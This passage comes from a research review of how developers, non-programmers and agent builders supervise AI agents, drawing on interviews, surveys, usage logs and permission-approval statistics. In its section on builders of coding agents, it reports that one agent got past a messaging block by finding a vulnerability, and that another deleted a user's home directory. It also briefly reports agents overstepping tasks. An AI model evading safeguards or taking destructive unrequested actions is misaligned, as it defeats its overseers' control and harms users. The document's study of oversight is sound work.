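| Reviewing afterwards | Read the changes; ran tests; asked another model to judge | Code that someone else wrote is slow to read, and each correction means another review |

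Half of this work happens before the agent does anything, so a test that counts the mistakes people find in an agent's finished output would miss it. The test would miss both the user who prevented a mistake by adding a line to a settings file and the user who assumed that somebody else had added it.

Developers said they rarely watched an agent at work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect a key reason was that the developers delegated small, quick tasks, though the developers did not say this themselves. When developers did suspect trouble, it was often because a run was taking too long or a conversation had grown very long. These are sensible signs that an agent is stuck, but they don't help developers notice an agent that does the wrong thing quickly.

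Kumar and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with participants following the agent live after 84% of prompts. Both findings can be true, because someone new to a tool, on another person's computer and with a researcher listening, has little to do but watch. The 84% is therefore probably closer to a maximum than an average. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% of respondents said that they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 40% said that they let it run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and evidently some do both, depending on the job.

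### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four assumptions that let developers review faster. One is that the agent did what its plan said. A developer who relied on this explained, "I don't care what it does in between." But a person who reviews only the plan will miss anything the agent did that wasn't in it. Eight of the 13 people whom Huang and colleagues observed said that agents might do more than they were asked, such as creating extra files or installing unneeded packages.

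Another assumption is that code that passes its tests is correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and a failed test points to the problem. But developers often have the agent write the tests too, so if it misunderstands the task, the same mistake can end up in both the code and the tests meant to catch it. One developer was willing to treat the code as a black box only if people took full responsibility for the tests. A hurried team could easily forget that condition and still treat the code as a black box.

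Developers also skimmed, assuming they would notice anything badly wrong. When the work was beyond their expertise, they trusted the agent because they had little else to go on. One gave two agents the same prompt and took agreement as a good sign. That is reasonable when the agents fail in different ways, but two models may make the same mistakes.

Huang and colleagues' sessions support the finding about unfamiliar work. The nine participants using an agent to write code in their own field reviewed every change it made. Of the four working outside their field, one wrote the code himself. The other three did not necessarily read the agent's code, though they watched its decisions closely and rejected some of the software it tried to install. With so few people the pattern could be a coincidence, but it has now appeared with two methods, and it means that users check less where they are least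 able to notice a mistake. The treasurer is in this position with everything except the payments.

Huang and colleagues conclude that professionals control agents rather than "vibe", meaning trust the output without reviewing it. That fairly summarizes what they saw, but their participants were experienced and had a researcher on the call for 45 minutes, a setting that brings out good habits. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that with three hours until a deadline, "I'm not going to read anything." A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration, while another read every line of code destined for a larger system because colleagues would make decisions based on it. Control seems to depend on the stakes and time pressure at least as much as on experience.

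### Why people approve

*Let the Agent Do It?* cites Anthropic's finding that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A log can count these approvals, but the people interviewed for the study gave at least four different reasons for them.

Some people approve an agent's requests without reading them because stopping to read defeats the purpose of using an agent. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some have seen the same request many times. One of them worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding the requests all alike. Some are in a rush to deliver, and others approve freely because the agent is working in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. For this last group, a quick approval is a considered decision about risk, though it would look the same as any other in a log.

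The survey gives rough figures for these habits. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers suspect is an underestimate. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Elsewhere in the survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. The gap between 48% and 70% is a reason to word such questions carefully, since people are more comfortable claiming to pay close attention than claiming to read requests.

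Of the respondents, 98% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds of access, yet 62% said they would never let it have sensitive data. They probably gave little thought to how these answers fit together, since an agent gets sensitive data by reading it. Someone who thinks of "read" as the harmless option may approve a request to open a folder without asking what else is in it. An interviewer can ask respondents about the two answers together, whereas a questionnaire can only record them.

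Interviews also show what people imagine an agent is doing when they cannot see it. One practitioner reported understanding "only observable things". Another could not tell what sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts to work in parallel, were doing or what instructions they had. A third approved an action expecting one thing and then watched the agent do something else. In the survey, 63% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. These findings show what users will be relying on when something goes wrong, but they are not evidence of what the agents were doing. Some users have learned to live with the uncertainty, including one who said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to."

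### People who do not write software

Almost all the evidence so far comes from programmers. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, studied the general public instead. They collected 102 agent products advertised to non-specialists and sorted what the products promised into three groups: operating other software for the user, creating documents, and supplying analysis or advice. They then had 31 people think aloud while trying a task of each kind with two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, and interviewed the participants.

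Participants generally completed the tasks and were impressed, but they ran into five problems. The agents' capabilities did not match what people expected. The agents acted as though users already trusted them, without having done anything to earn that trust. They had a fixed way of working with people, produced more messages than people could comfortably follow, and were poor at recognizing their own limits.

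The safety concern is how these problems combine. A user like the treasurer, who has no tests to run as a programmer would, has to judge the agent by its own messages. There are too many of them, and the agent may not detect when a task is beyond its abilities. This inference goes further than the study does. Shome and colleagues deliberately chose simple tasks that the agents could do, so their sessions show how people get lost while delegating, but give little evidence of what the same people would do if an agent were about to pay the wrong supplier.

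### Where accounts and behaviour part

People can be wrong about something as basic as how long their own work took. Huang and colleagues report that in a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, experienced developers were 19% slower when they had AI to help them. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, the developers nevertheless perceived a gain. The 19% figure is weak evidence about today's tools, and the same paper cites a 2026 study at Microsoft in which developers who adopted coding agents went on to complete more changes. The misjudgement still matters for interviews, because if professional developers can't tell whether they are faster or slower, there is little reason to trust their sense of how carefully they read the thirtieth prompt of the day.

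Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of claim more closely in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files of code. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. Any difference in reading therefore came from the label and not from the code.

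Afterwards, many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They did look at it for longer. The label added about five seconds to the roughly 15 they spent on one six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex 25-line passage. But thoroughness did not change by the researchers' measure, which was how far the eye jumped between resting points. Short jumps go with line-by-line reading and long ones with skimming. The label's estimated effect on jump length was close to zero, at 0.01 on the model's logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10.

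The opposite mismatch also occurred. Twenty of the 32 said they had applied the same criteria to all the code, but even people who reported no change in approach tended to give the labelled passages an extra glance.

The participants had spent more time, so it would be unfair to say they were fooling themselves when they called this "more thorough". Eye movement length is also only a proxy for care, and someone who reads a line twice at the same pace has arguably been more thorough than someone who reads it once. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them. The study therefore does not show whether the extra seconds did any good, which is what would be most useful to know for safety.

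These gaps affect how a researcher can use each kind of answer. The 48% who say they read permission requests carefully should not go into a risk estimate as the chance that a user notices a bad action, because the figure measures how people see themselves, probably generously. Where the behaviour matters, the researcher needs a second measure of it, such as a recording or the time between a prompt and the reply. Playing the recording back to the participant and asking what was going on at that moment also helps. The explanation could still be a reconstruction, but it will be about something that happened.

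### Interviews led by an AI

A language model can also conduct the interview, as Anthropic's tool Anthropic Interviewer does. It asks a planned set of questions, follows up on the answers, which a questionnaire can't do, and can talk to thousands of people at once, far more than a human interviewer could. This scale helps safety researchers because they most want to hear about rare, serious incidents. If one user in 100 has had a particular experience, 18 interviews have about a 17% chance of including such a user, while 1,000 interviews are almost certain to include one. Even if only one user in 1,000 has had the experience, 1,000 interviews have a 63% chance of including one.

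Interviewing more people does not close the gap between what people say and what they do. If most people wrongly believe that they read prompts carefully, a sample of 1,000 will give the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error. An AI interviewer that has only the person's words will miss a link the person overlooked, and it cannot look at their phone. The people who agree to discuss agents with an AI may also be those most at ease with AI, and some will be guarded if the company asking about an agent's failures also sells the agent. Others may tell a machine what they would be embarrassed to tell a person. Researchers would have to test which effect is larger in each study, for example by giving a random part of the sample a human interviewer.

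With 1,000 transcripts, a model will probably do the coding as well as the interviewing, and the researcher should then code a sample by hand and compute the agreement, as for any second coder. Researchers might use AI-led interviews to reach many people, then have a person call back everyone who mentions something alarming. If one treasurer in 1,000 says in passing that the agent once paid a supplier she had told it to leave alone, somebody should call her and ask to see the messages.

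## Studying the people who build agents

The treasurer's agent asks her about new account numbers, but not about an invoice twice the usual size, because its builders designed it that way. They also chose what the approval screen shows. Users bring attention and judgement, but builders determine what users can notice and whether "stop" still works. When a builder puts off a safeguard, or never learns that a run went wrong, every user is at risk. Interviews with builders can therefore reveal hazards that no user has encountered yet, and explain why a hazard the whole team knows about has not been fixed.

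### Thirty-five builders at IBM

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 people from different product teams at IBM, whose agents mostly handled customer support, information technology or internal corporate services. Each builder first filled in a questionnaire, describing their product, picking the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight (including reliability, privacy and accountability), and rating how relevant a set of risks under each chosen principle was to the product. The researchers then put five of the risks that the builder had rated as relevant on a shared online board.

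The interview took about an hour. For each principle, the interviewer asked about the last time the team had discussed a risk of that kind, just as one would ask the treasurer about her last prompt. The builder ranked the five risks and explained the top and bottom choices. The builder then did the bow-tie exercise on one risk the team had tried to reduce. For every control the builder placed on the diagram, the interviewer asked what had made it hard to apply and what the team had given up for it.

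Inaccuracy was the most common concern, raised by 19 of the 35 builders. They worried that errors pile up over a long task. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and no later step repairs an earlier one, a 10-step task comes out right about 82% of the time and a 50-step task about 36%. Sixteen builders talked about actions that nobody could explain or trace afterwards, 14 about agents leaking personal or confidential information, and ten about damage to the systems an agent connects to. One agent drew the attention of the company's security team by trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything else on a machine. Eight worried that an agent would break the rules its builders had written for it, and one of them concluded that such rules were "not really constraints".

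These numbers show how many people raised each concern. The 35 people were not all asked about the same list of concerns, so the 16 who did not mention inaccuracy may well have been worried about it too.

When builders ranked the risks, they mostly reasoned from what would hurt the product. Fourteen considered whether the agent would do its job badly, 13 whether users would stop trusting or using it, 12 how bad a failure in live use would be, and 11 what regulators might do. Builders also ranked a risk lower if they trusted their current system. One thought invented tool calls were a lesser worry because the agents, especially those on larger models, no longer made them. Researchers should record beliefs like this, because they can be tested.

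Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that builders ranked a risk higher when nobody knew how to fix it. That is encouraging, but the builders gave up nothing by putting a card at the top of a board, and they described something different when a safeguard would take time from their other work.

### Why known risks stay unfixed

| Obstacle | Builders who described it (of 35) | What it looked like |
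|---|---|---|
| Engineering cost | 22 | Safeguards complicate the system and need upkeep as attacks change |
| Limited ownership of the risk | 15 | The risk sits in another team's component, or seems to be someone else's job |
| Worse performance | 12 | Taking away tools or data makes the agent less useful |
| Other business priorities | 10 | The team builds features first |
| Time pressure | 9 | Products and models change faster than the team can test a safeguard |
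| Running cost | 6 | Each extra check needs more computation |
| Conflicting priorities between teams | 6 | Another team doesn't consider its own flaw urgent |

Telling builders more about risks would remove hardly any of these obstacles. One builder knew that a tool their agent depended on had a vulnerability, but the team that owned the tool had other priorities, so the builder's team had to look for a workaround. Another said "I'm the tech guy" and left whatever engineering couldn't fix to the organisation. That might be a fair division of labour if someone in the organisation had taken responsibility for those problems, but we can't tell from the interview whether anyone had.

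Builders also disagreed about what they owe the user. One called the agent just a tool and said that if it works badly, the office worker using it is to blame. Another insisted on separating the agent's failures from the worker's, because nobody should lose a job over an agent's mistake. A builder who holds the first view has less reason to make an approval screen easier to understand, so it's worth asking every builder on a team who is at fault when a user approves something harmful.

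Even willing teams had trouble managing risks. Ten builders struggled to assess them, for example because no one could say what the correct output was. Thirteen said that mature safeguards did not exist yet. Seventeen worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, often because a language model did the checking and could err in the same unpredictable way as the agent. One builder called a written disclaimer, which the team had counted as a safeguard, "a crappy solution".

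### Safeguards that make the product less of an agent

The builders often reduced risk by limiting the agent's freedom. Fifteen fixed some of its actions or the form of its answers in advance, eight narrowed the tools it could use, seven made it wait for a person's approval, and five gave it easier goals. One team ended up with a predefined workflow instead of an adaptable agent. Lee and colleagues see this as the central tension in the work, because companies add autonomy to make a product valuable and builders then remove some of it to make the product safe. If the charity's agent can pay only accounts on a fixed list, it won't send money to a fraudster's new account. But it also can't pay a new supplier, so the treasurer has to go back to typing in bank details at night.

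Teams outside IBM face the same tension. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams in many industries. Its main analysis covers the 86 survey responses about agents already in use or on trial. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. The teams said they deliberately gave up capability to keep their agents controllable. Several released their agents to colleagues first, because mistakes there did less harm and someone was around to catch them. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, so agents may now take more steps before a person steps in.

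Still, the tension is weaker for some safeguards than for others. An agent whose actions a user can undo can do everything it did before, although Lee and colleagues count reversible actions among the constraints on an agent. In the earlier formula, an undo raises *a*, the chance that somebody who has understood an error can still stop or reverse it, and it may make people willing to delegate more. However, two of the IBM builders pointed out that some of their agents' actions cannot be reversed. A readable record of what the agent did also doesn't limit what it can do. In an interview, the researcher can ask what each safeguard on the bow-tie stops the user from doing. Where the answer is "nothing", the safeguard should be easier to defend when time is short.

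### The harms furthest from the product

Lee and colleagues conclude that builders paid less attention to privacy and job loss than to harms close to the product. They contrast this with an earlier survey of around 10,000 people in ten countries, in which both were among the public's main concerns about AI.

The builders did care about privacy, but they were mostly thinking of data leaks. Fourteen worried about leaks, and according to the participant details in the paper, 18 of the 35 chose privacy and security as one of their three principles. They said much less about how much an agent has to read to be useful. The charity's agent opens every message in the mailbox, including a donor's letter about an illness, and it can do that for years without leaking anything. The donor is an affected third party who neither chose the agent nor knows about it.

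The gap on social harms is clearer, since only three builders chose human, social and environmental wellbeing. Part of that gap comes from the questionnaire, however. Builders could pick three principles out of eight, and a builder with a product to ship will probably pick reliability over the effect on employment. Only risks under the chosen principles could reach the ranking board, so most builders never had to place job losses on it. Users' over-reliance on the agent, which matters a great deal for oversight, was missing from most boards for the same reason. It came under "human-centred values", which only two builders chose.

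A researcher repeating the exercise could let builders choose most of the cards but give everyone the same two or three, such as over-reliance and harm to people who don't use the product. Lee and colleagues' script also usefully has the interviewer ask who each consequence on the bow-tie would affect. The interviewer can keep asking until the builder can't think of anyone else.

### People who build coding agents

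In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) studied people who build software-engineering (SE) agents, which write and repair code. They interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations for 60 to 75 minutes each between February and May 2026, then surveyed others to see whether the findings held more widely. They kept 80 of the 89 survey responses and discarded the rest because the answers gave too little evidence that the respondent had built such an agent.

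Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they had no reliable way to tell whether their agent's work was good. Teams often judge a coding agent by running existing human-written tests, which may be out of date or reject a better solution. One interviewee could get different scores from two runs of the same model and software, so they could not tell bad luck from bad design. Public benchmarks stopped being useful within about three months as companies tuned their agents to them. When the company that supplies the model updates it, the agent may also behave differently even though its builders have changed nothing.

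This matters for the "clean record" problem. A builder who says the agent passed its safety tests is describing how one version did on one day, on a measure that most interviewees distrusted. Researchers have reason to ask when the tests last ran and whether the model has changed since.

Some teams were also reluctant to add safeguards that might slow the agent down. "Everyone knows it is dangerous," one interviewee said, explaining that for efficiency they dealt with problems as they occurred. In one live product, an agent blocked from broadcasting messages wrote scripts for nearly an hour until it found a vulnerability and got past the block. In another incident, an agent started several thousand helpers, which ran out of room for their instructions, forgot them and deleted a user's home directory. Summer Yue suspected much the same cause when she lost her email, though her agent was working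 alone.

The researchers advise putting the most important limits in software rather than in the agent's written instructions. The software can intercept a tool call, give the agent the least access it needs, or refuse to continue without a person's authorisation. Of the survey respondents who rated this practice, 80.8% called it effective, though this figure reflects builders' opinions, not a measured fall in accidents. Only 53.9% called another common practice effective, that of letting an AI maintain code that no one on the team understands any longer. One interviewee compared such code to a landmine that might eventually explode.

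The IBM builders said they added limits until their products were barely agents, while some builders of coding agents said they left limits out. Their customers may explain the difference, since several IBM products served regulated industries and coding agents compete on how much they get done. Lee and colleagues also recruited only people who had already worked on risks, which would make IBM look more careful than it is.

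### From complaint to tool

Sixteen of the IBM builders worried about actions they couldn't trace. Debugging tools try to address this by helping builders find and fix the causes of agents' errors. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) describe how they used builders' complaints to design a tool, which they then tested. They began with hour-long interviews with five people at Microsoft who had built teams of agents, in which one agent plans and others browse the web, read files or write code.

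To find out why a run had failed, the interviewees saved 50 to 100 or more messages to a text file and read through them. They said agents often made a sensible plan, carried out the first few steps correctly and then got stuck. To try a fix, they had to restart from the beginning and wait, and the error might not come back. The researchers turned these complaints into four design goals and built AGDebugger, which they tested with 14 other people.

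| Complaint | Feature | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Long conversations between agents are hard to follow | A message history and a coloured map of the run | Participants gave the map 4.1 out of 5, but still read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before changing anything |
| Nobody can stop a run halfway, go back and try something else | Pausing, stepping, and resetting to an earlier message after editing it | Participants gave resetting 4.9 out of 5, and everyone used it |
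| Trying out new settings takes too long | A panel for changing an agent's model or standing instructions | Nobody used it |

The first six participants looked for errors in two failed runs, once with the full tool and once with a version that had no reset or map. Five preferred the full tool, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both. The other eight each had half an hour to steer one failed run to the right answer, using a list of the errors the first group had found, and two succeeded. This part had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded with a text file. The high ratings show that people want to rewind an agent, but it is still unclear whether rewinding makes them better at finding faults.

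Four of the five interviewees had complained about the problem the settings panel addressed, but the panel went unused in the test. The test participants had not built the agents they were given and seemed afraid of breaking them. The interviewees all had experience with the underlying framework, and two were among its main contributors. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the panel would have helped the people who asked for it. A team using the same method should take the tool back to its interviewees and let them use it on their own failed runs, preferably over weeks.

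Participants also couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the same agents may act differently on a second attempt. If a failed run would succeed three times in ten when restarted unchanged, an edit that does nothing will look like a fix three times in ten. Builders can check whether an edit helped by running both the edited and unedited versions several times and comparing the results. *InconLens* (2026) makes the related criticism that AGDebugger and similar tools help a builder examine one run but not why repeated runs of the same task differ.

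In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested a debugger they had built for coding agents. They gave 12 people either the debugger or the raw log with any ordinary tool they liked. Participants with the debugger found the planted fault in the agent's program 60% of the time, against 17% for the others, and rated their frustration at 2.4 out of 7, against 5.4. Their understanding of what the agent had done hardly differed, at 67% against 64%. With so few people, the difference in finding faults is promising, while the difference in understanding is too small to distinguish from no difference. Hutter and Pradel started from their own list of difficulties, not from interviews. They also planted the faults in the ordinary code around the model, so the result is weaker evidence about faults in the model's own judgement.

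AgentStepper also uses a language model to summarize each event in one sentence, so that builders can skim a run. They can open the full text, but a builder in a hurry may rely on the summary, just as a hurried user relies on the agent's own report. A study of such a tool should include a run in which the summary leaves out an important detail.

Epperson and colleagues found that AGDebugger can return an agent to an earlier state but can't unsend an email. Builders can use this limit in safety work by going through a run and marking each step that a reset wouldn't reverse. The marked steps are where the product most needs a check before the agent acts.

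### Running the study inside a company

People who build a product have reasons to describe it favourably, and they may do so even more when the interviewer works for the same company. Pan and colleagues used interviewers with no tie to the organisation and labelled each case with a code. At IBM, the sole interviewer and all three people who coded the transcripts worked for the company at the time, although outside authors joined the discussion of the themes. An insider gets access and understands the systems. The remark about the disclaimer suggests that some builders spoke freely to an insider, but we can't tell from it what others held back.

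Lyu and colleagues gave interviewees random identifiers and asked them for particular incidents and failures, which are harder to polish than general statements. They also sent a draft to 15 interviewees. The eight who replied all agreed with it. The other seven may have been busy or may have disagreed.

When a study takes place inside a company, the participants' managers shouldn't learn who took part. Product descriptions can also identify people, so Lyu and colleagues withheld what four of their interviewees were working on. The researcher also needs to agree beforehand what will happen if an interview uncovers a live danger, such as the one in the IBM test, where an intruder could have taken over the machine running an agent. One workable rule is that the researcher reports the flaw at once and never says who described it. The consent form should explain this rule.

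Researchers should recruit from every team whose work affects the hazard. Lee and colleagues heard from a builder who depended on another team's faulty tool, but not from the team that owned it, which might have had a good reason for its priorities or might never have received the request for a fix. For a misdirected payment, the researcher would want to speak to the people responsible for the invoice reader, the connection to the bank, the approval screen and the choice of model. Each can mark the controls they believe are theirs on the same bow-tie diagram. The researcher should report as findings any control that nobody marks and any that two teams each assume the other maintains.

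A ranking shows which risks builders consider important, but not what they did about them, so the interview should also cover what the team postponed:

- Which safeguard did the team leave out of the last release, or ship in a weaker form?
- What did people work on instead?
- Who decided, and did anyone object?
- What would have to happen for the team to take it up again?

Interviews with developers, like interviews with users, need a second measure, and the team's task list can serve as one. It shows when someone first proposed a safeguard and how many times the team postponed it to a later release. The right response depends on the reason for the delay. If the safeguard cost too much to build, a shared component might help. If no one owned the risk, someone senior has to assign it. If the team always says it will add the safeguard after the next release, the researcher should find out what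 happened after the last one.

A study of one firm has a sample of one for anything the firm decides for everybody, such as deadlines, review boards or who may stop a launch. Thirty-five interviews at IBM can show how ownership gets lost there, but even 100 would not show how often it gets lost at other firms. IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide governance tools at the time, and Lee and colleagues did not assess how well either covered agents. Studies that sample many firms have their own biases. Pan and colleagues note that company policy determined which teams could accept an interview, so the most secretive firms are probably missing. Of Lyu and colleagues' 20 interviewees, 15 worked for large technology companies.

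Review by the employer creates another problem, which the sample size doesn't reveal. Lee and colleagues disclose the limits that IBM's committee set. An employer might also ask to see the questions, the draft or the quotations, and if a paper doesn't mention this, readers can't tell whether it happened. Researchers should negotiate these terms before the first interview and publish them with the results, including whether the company could have stopped publication.

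## Reading usage records and incident reports

Interviews reach a few dozen people at a time, while usage records can cover a product's whole user base. The records include the instructions people typed, the commands the agent ran, and the prompts people approved or refused. They can also include private material, such as a treasurer's messages to suppliers or a donor's letter about an illness, so researchers need a way to count what the records contain without reading them.

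### Counting without reading

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built for this and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher writes questions, such as "What is the user trying to do?" or "Does the user tell the agent to stop?", and a model answers them for every session in a sample, leaving out identifying details.
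2. Software counts the answers to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. It converts each answer to an open question into a string of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and then sorts them into groups.
3. The tool drops any group with too few sessions or too few users.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group. A further check by a model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information.

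The researcher sees the titles, descriptions and counts, but not the sessions. Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people in one set of results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that a deliberate attacker could defeat the protections in a copy of the system.

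The 94% figure describes how well the tool identifies topics. Safety researchers usually want judgements about behaviour, such as whether the agent went beyond its task. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the 2024 tests did not cover such judgements.

The appendix also describes several errors that matter for safety work. A model asked "What did the agent do wrong?" will find a fault in every session, however ordinary, unless it can answer "nothing notable". The instructions for writing descriptions encourage the model to name harmful behaviour plainly, so a group's title tends to sound worse than the typical conversation in it. About 3% of conversations in the original tests did not clearly match their group's description. The groups also change between runs, since the same behaviour described in two ways can end up in two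 groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure how common a harm is by counting with fixed categories, not by the size of a group.

Fixed categories can still mislead when an event is rare. Suppose an agent overreaches in 50 of 10,000 sessions. The model that labels the sessions catches 45 of the 50, but it also wrongly labels 2% of the other 9,950, which is 199. The researcher will report 244 cases, or 2.4%, about five times the true rate of 0.5%. In more than four-fifths of those cases the agent did nothing wrong. If the researcher knows the share of real cases that the model catches (*s*) and the share of ordinary sessions that it wrongly labels (*f*), there is a correction:

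true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or 0.5%. But the result depends heavily on *f*. If the team estimated *f* at 1.5%, it would calculate a true rate of 1.1%. To estimate *f*, somebody has to read some sessions, so the team needs sessions whose users have agreed to have them read.

Three outside research groups ran studies with the tool in 2026, each on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) reports that the results were sensitive to the wording of the questions, and that mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The groups had first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude sessions, because people in WildChat use AI more casually. Anthropic withheld all the answers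 to one question from the University of Oxford team because it strongly suspected that the wording had gone wrong.

Dropping small groups protects privacy, but it also hides the rare behaviour that safety researchers most want to find. If the minimum were 50 sessions in a sample of 250,000, a behaviour that occurred in 49 sessions would be dropped or merged into a broader group. A behaviour missing from the results could therefore still occur in almost one in 5,000 sessions. Tamkin and colleagues say that the tool is not useful for rare but serious behaviour and cannot prove that something never happens. When Anthropic's safety staff look for abuse, they switch off the minimum sizes and can trace the results to accounts, with access limited to a few people. Outside researchers did not have that option in the 2026 studies.

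### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used these methods to study how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

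Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, more automatic approval doesn't mean less oversight, and rules that force people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Stepping in later does assume that the user can still correct a mistake, which is possible with a file edit but not with a sent email or, for the charity, some payments.

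Anthropic mentions two other explanations that fit the same figures. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people who wanted that setting from the start and took time to find it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however closely they watch.

The figures may also compare different people. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged nearly five a day. They may have trusted the agent more than others did from their first week. To find out whether experience changes people, a researcher would have to follow the same accounts from the first session to the 750th.

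A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions came from users who already had what they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Only some of these interruptions involved a person catching a mistake, so the 9% is not a rate of detected errors.

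It isn't clear that the difference between 5% and 9% is large. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", though they interrupt nearly twice as often per turn. Interruptions per session could still fall. A session of 20 turns with a 5% rate has one interruption on average, while a session of ten longer turns with a 9% rate has 0.9. Inside Anthropic, interventions per session did fall, from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The longest turns in Claude Code also got longer. One turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 25 minutes in October, and more than 45 minutes by January.

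Researchers can test the explanation about monitoring. If users who approve everything automatically are watching the agent instead, they should interrupt it more often in those sessions than in sessions where they approve each action. The two overall trends don't show this, because they could come from different sessions or different people.

The study also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A model labeled 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as involving a person, and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because people who checked the labels found that the model was nearly always right when it labeled an action as having no human involvement, but sometimes labeled an action as involving a person when none was involved. The model labeled 0.8% of actions as irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample.

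*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on company logs. It collects almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had chosen to record in public projects, with about 69% of the data coming from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. In another 45.7%, they waited for the agent to stop and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A study that counts only interruptions would therefore miss most of the supervision in this sample.

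Most of those objections were probably about quality rather than safety, and a model did the labelling here too. Developers who publish their sessions are enthusiasts, and the dataset may be missing sessions that people abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if missing failed sessions made up 20% of all sessions, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

### Why an approval rate says little

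In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its automated action review, the default for many Claude Code subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users had approved 97% of permission prompts and rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. They had started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed altogether.

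As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed a general tool such as Python, which can run almost anything.

Anthropic infers from the 97% that many users click through without reading. That may well be true, but the approval rate doesn't show it. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 prompts, of which five are dangerous:

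| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prompts rejected (of 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Safe prompts rejected (of 995) | 25 | 30 |
| Total approved (of 1,000) | 970 | 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Reviewer A prevents every accident and Reviewer B prevents none. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would have a 14% chance of stopping at least one of the five dangerous prompts (1 − 0.97⁵). A perfect reviewer would reject only those five and approve 99.5% of prompts, so a higher approval rate can be a sign of better reviewing. The 97% would be alarming on its own only if more than 3% of the prompts were dangerous, because then some dangerous ones must have been approved.

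To judge reviewers' decisions, a researcher needs to know which prompts were dangerous, and logs rarely record that. Researchers can get this information by planting dangerous prompts in a test, as Anthropic did with 1,053 paid testers.

The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything. But a person may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and the programmers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated planning as joint drafting. A plan is also written in ordinary language and appears before the work starts, when it is easy to change. The gap between the rejection rates for plans and prompts is therefore a reason to test whether people review plans better, but it isn't enough to show that they do.

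The 25% figure for bypassed sessions also mixes different situations. It counts a developer who reasonably turns off prompts inside a sandbox together with one who takes a large risk by doing so on a computer full of family photographs. Bypassed sessions produce few prompts or none, so people who have given up on prompts barely count towards the 97%. The rise from Anthropic's earlier figure of 93% doesn't prove that users became less careful. People with standing rules no longer see the prompts those rules cover, so the two percentages describe different sets of prompts.

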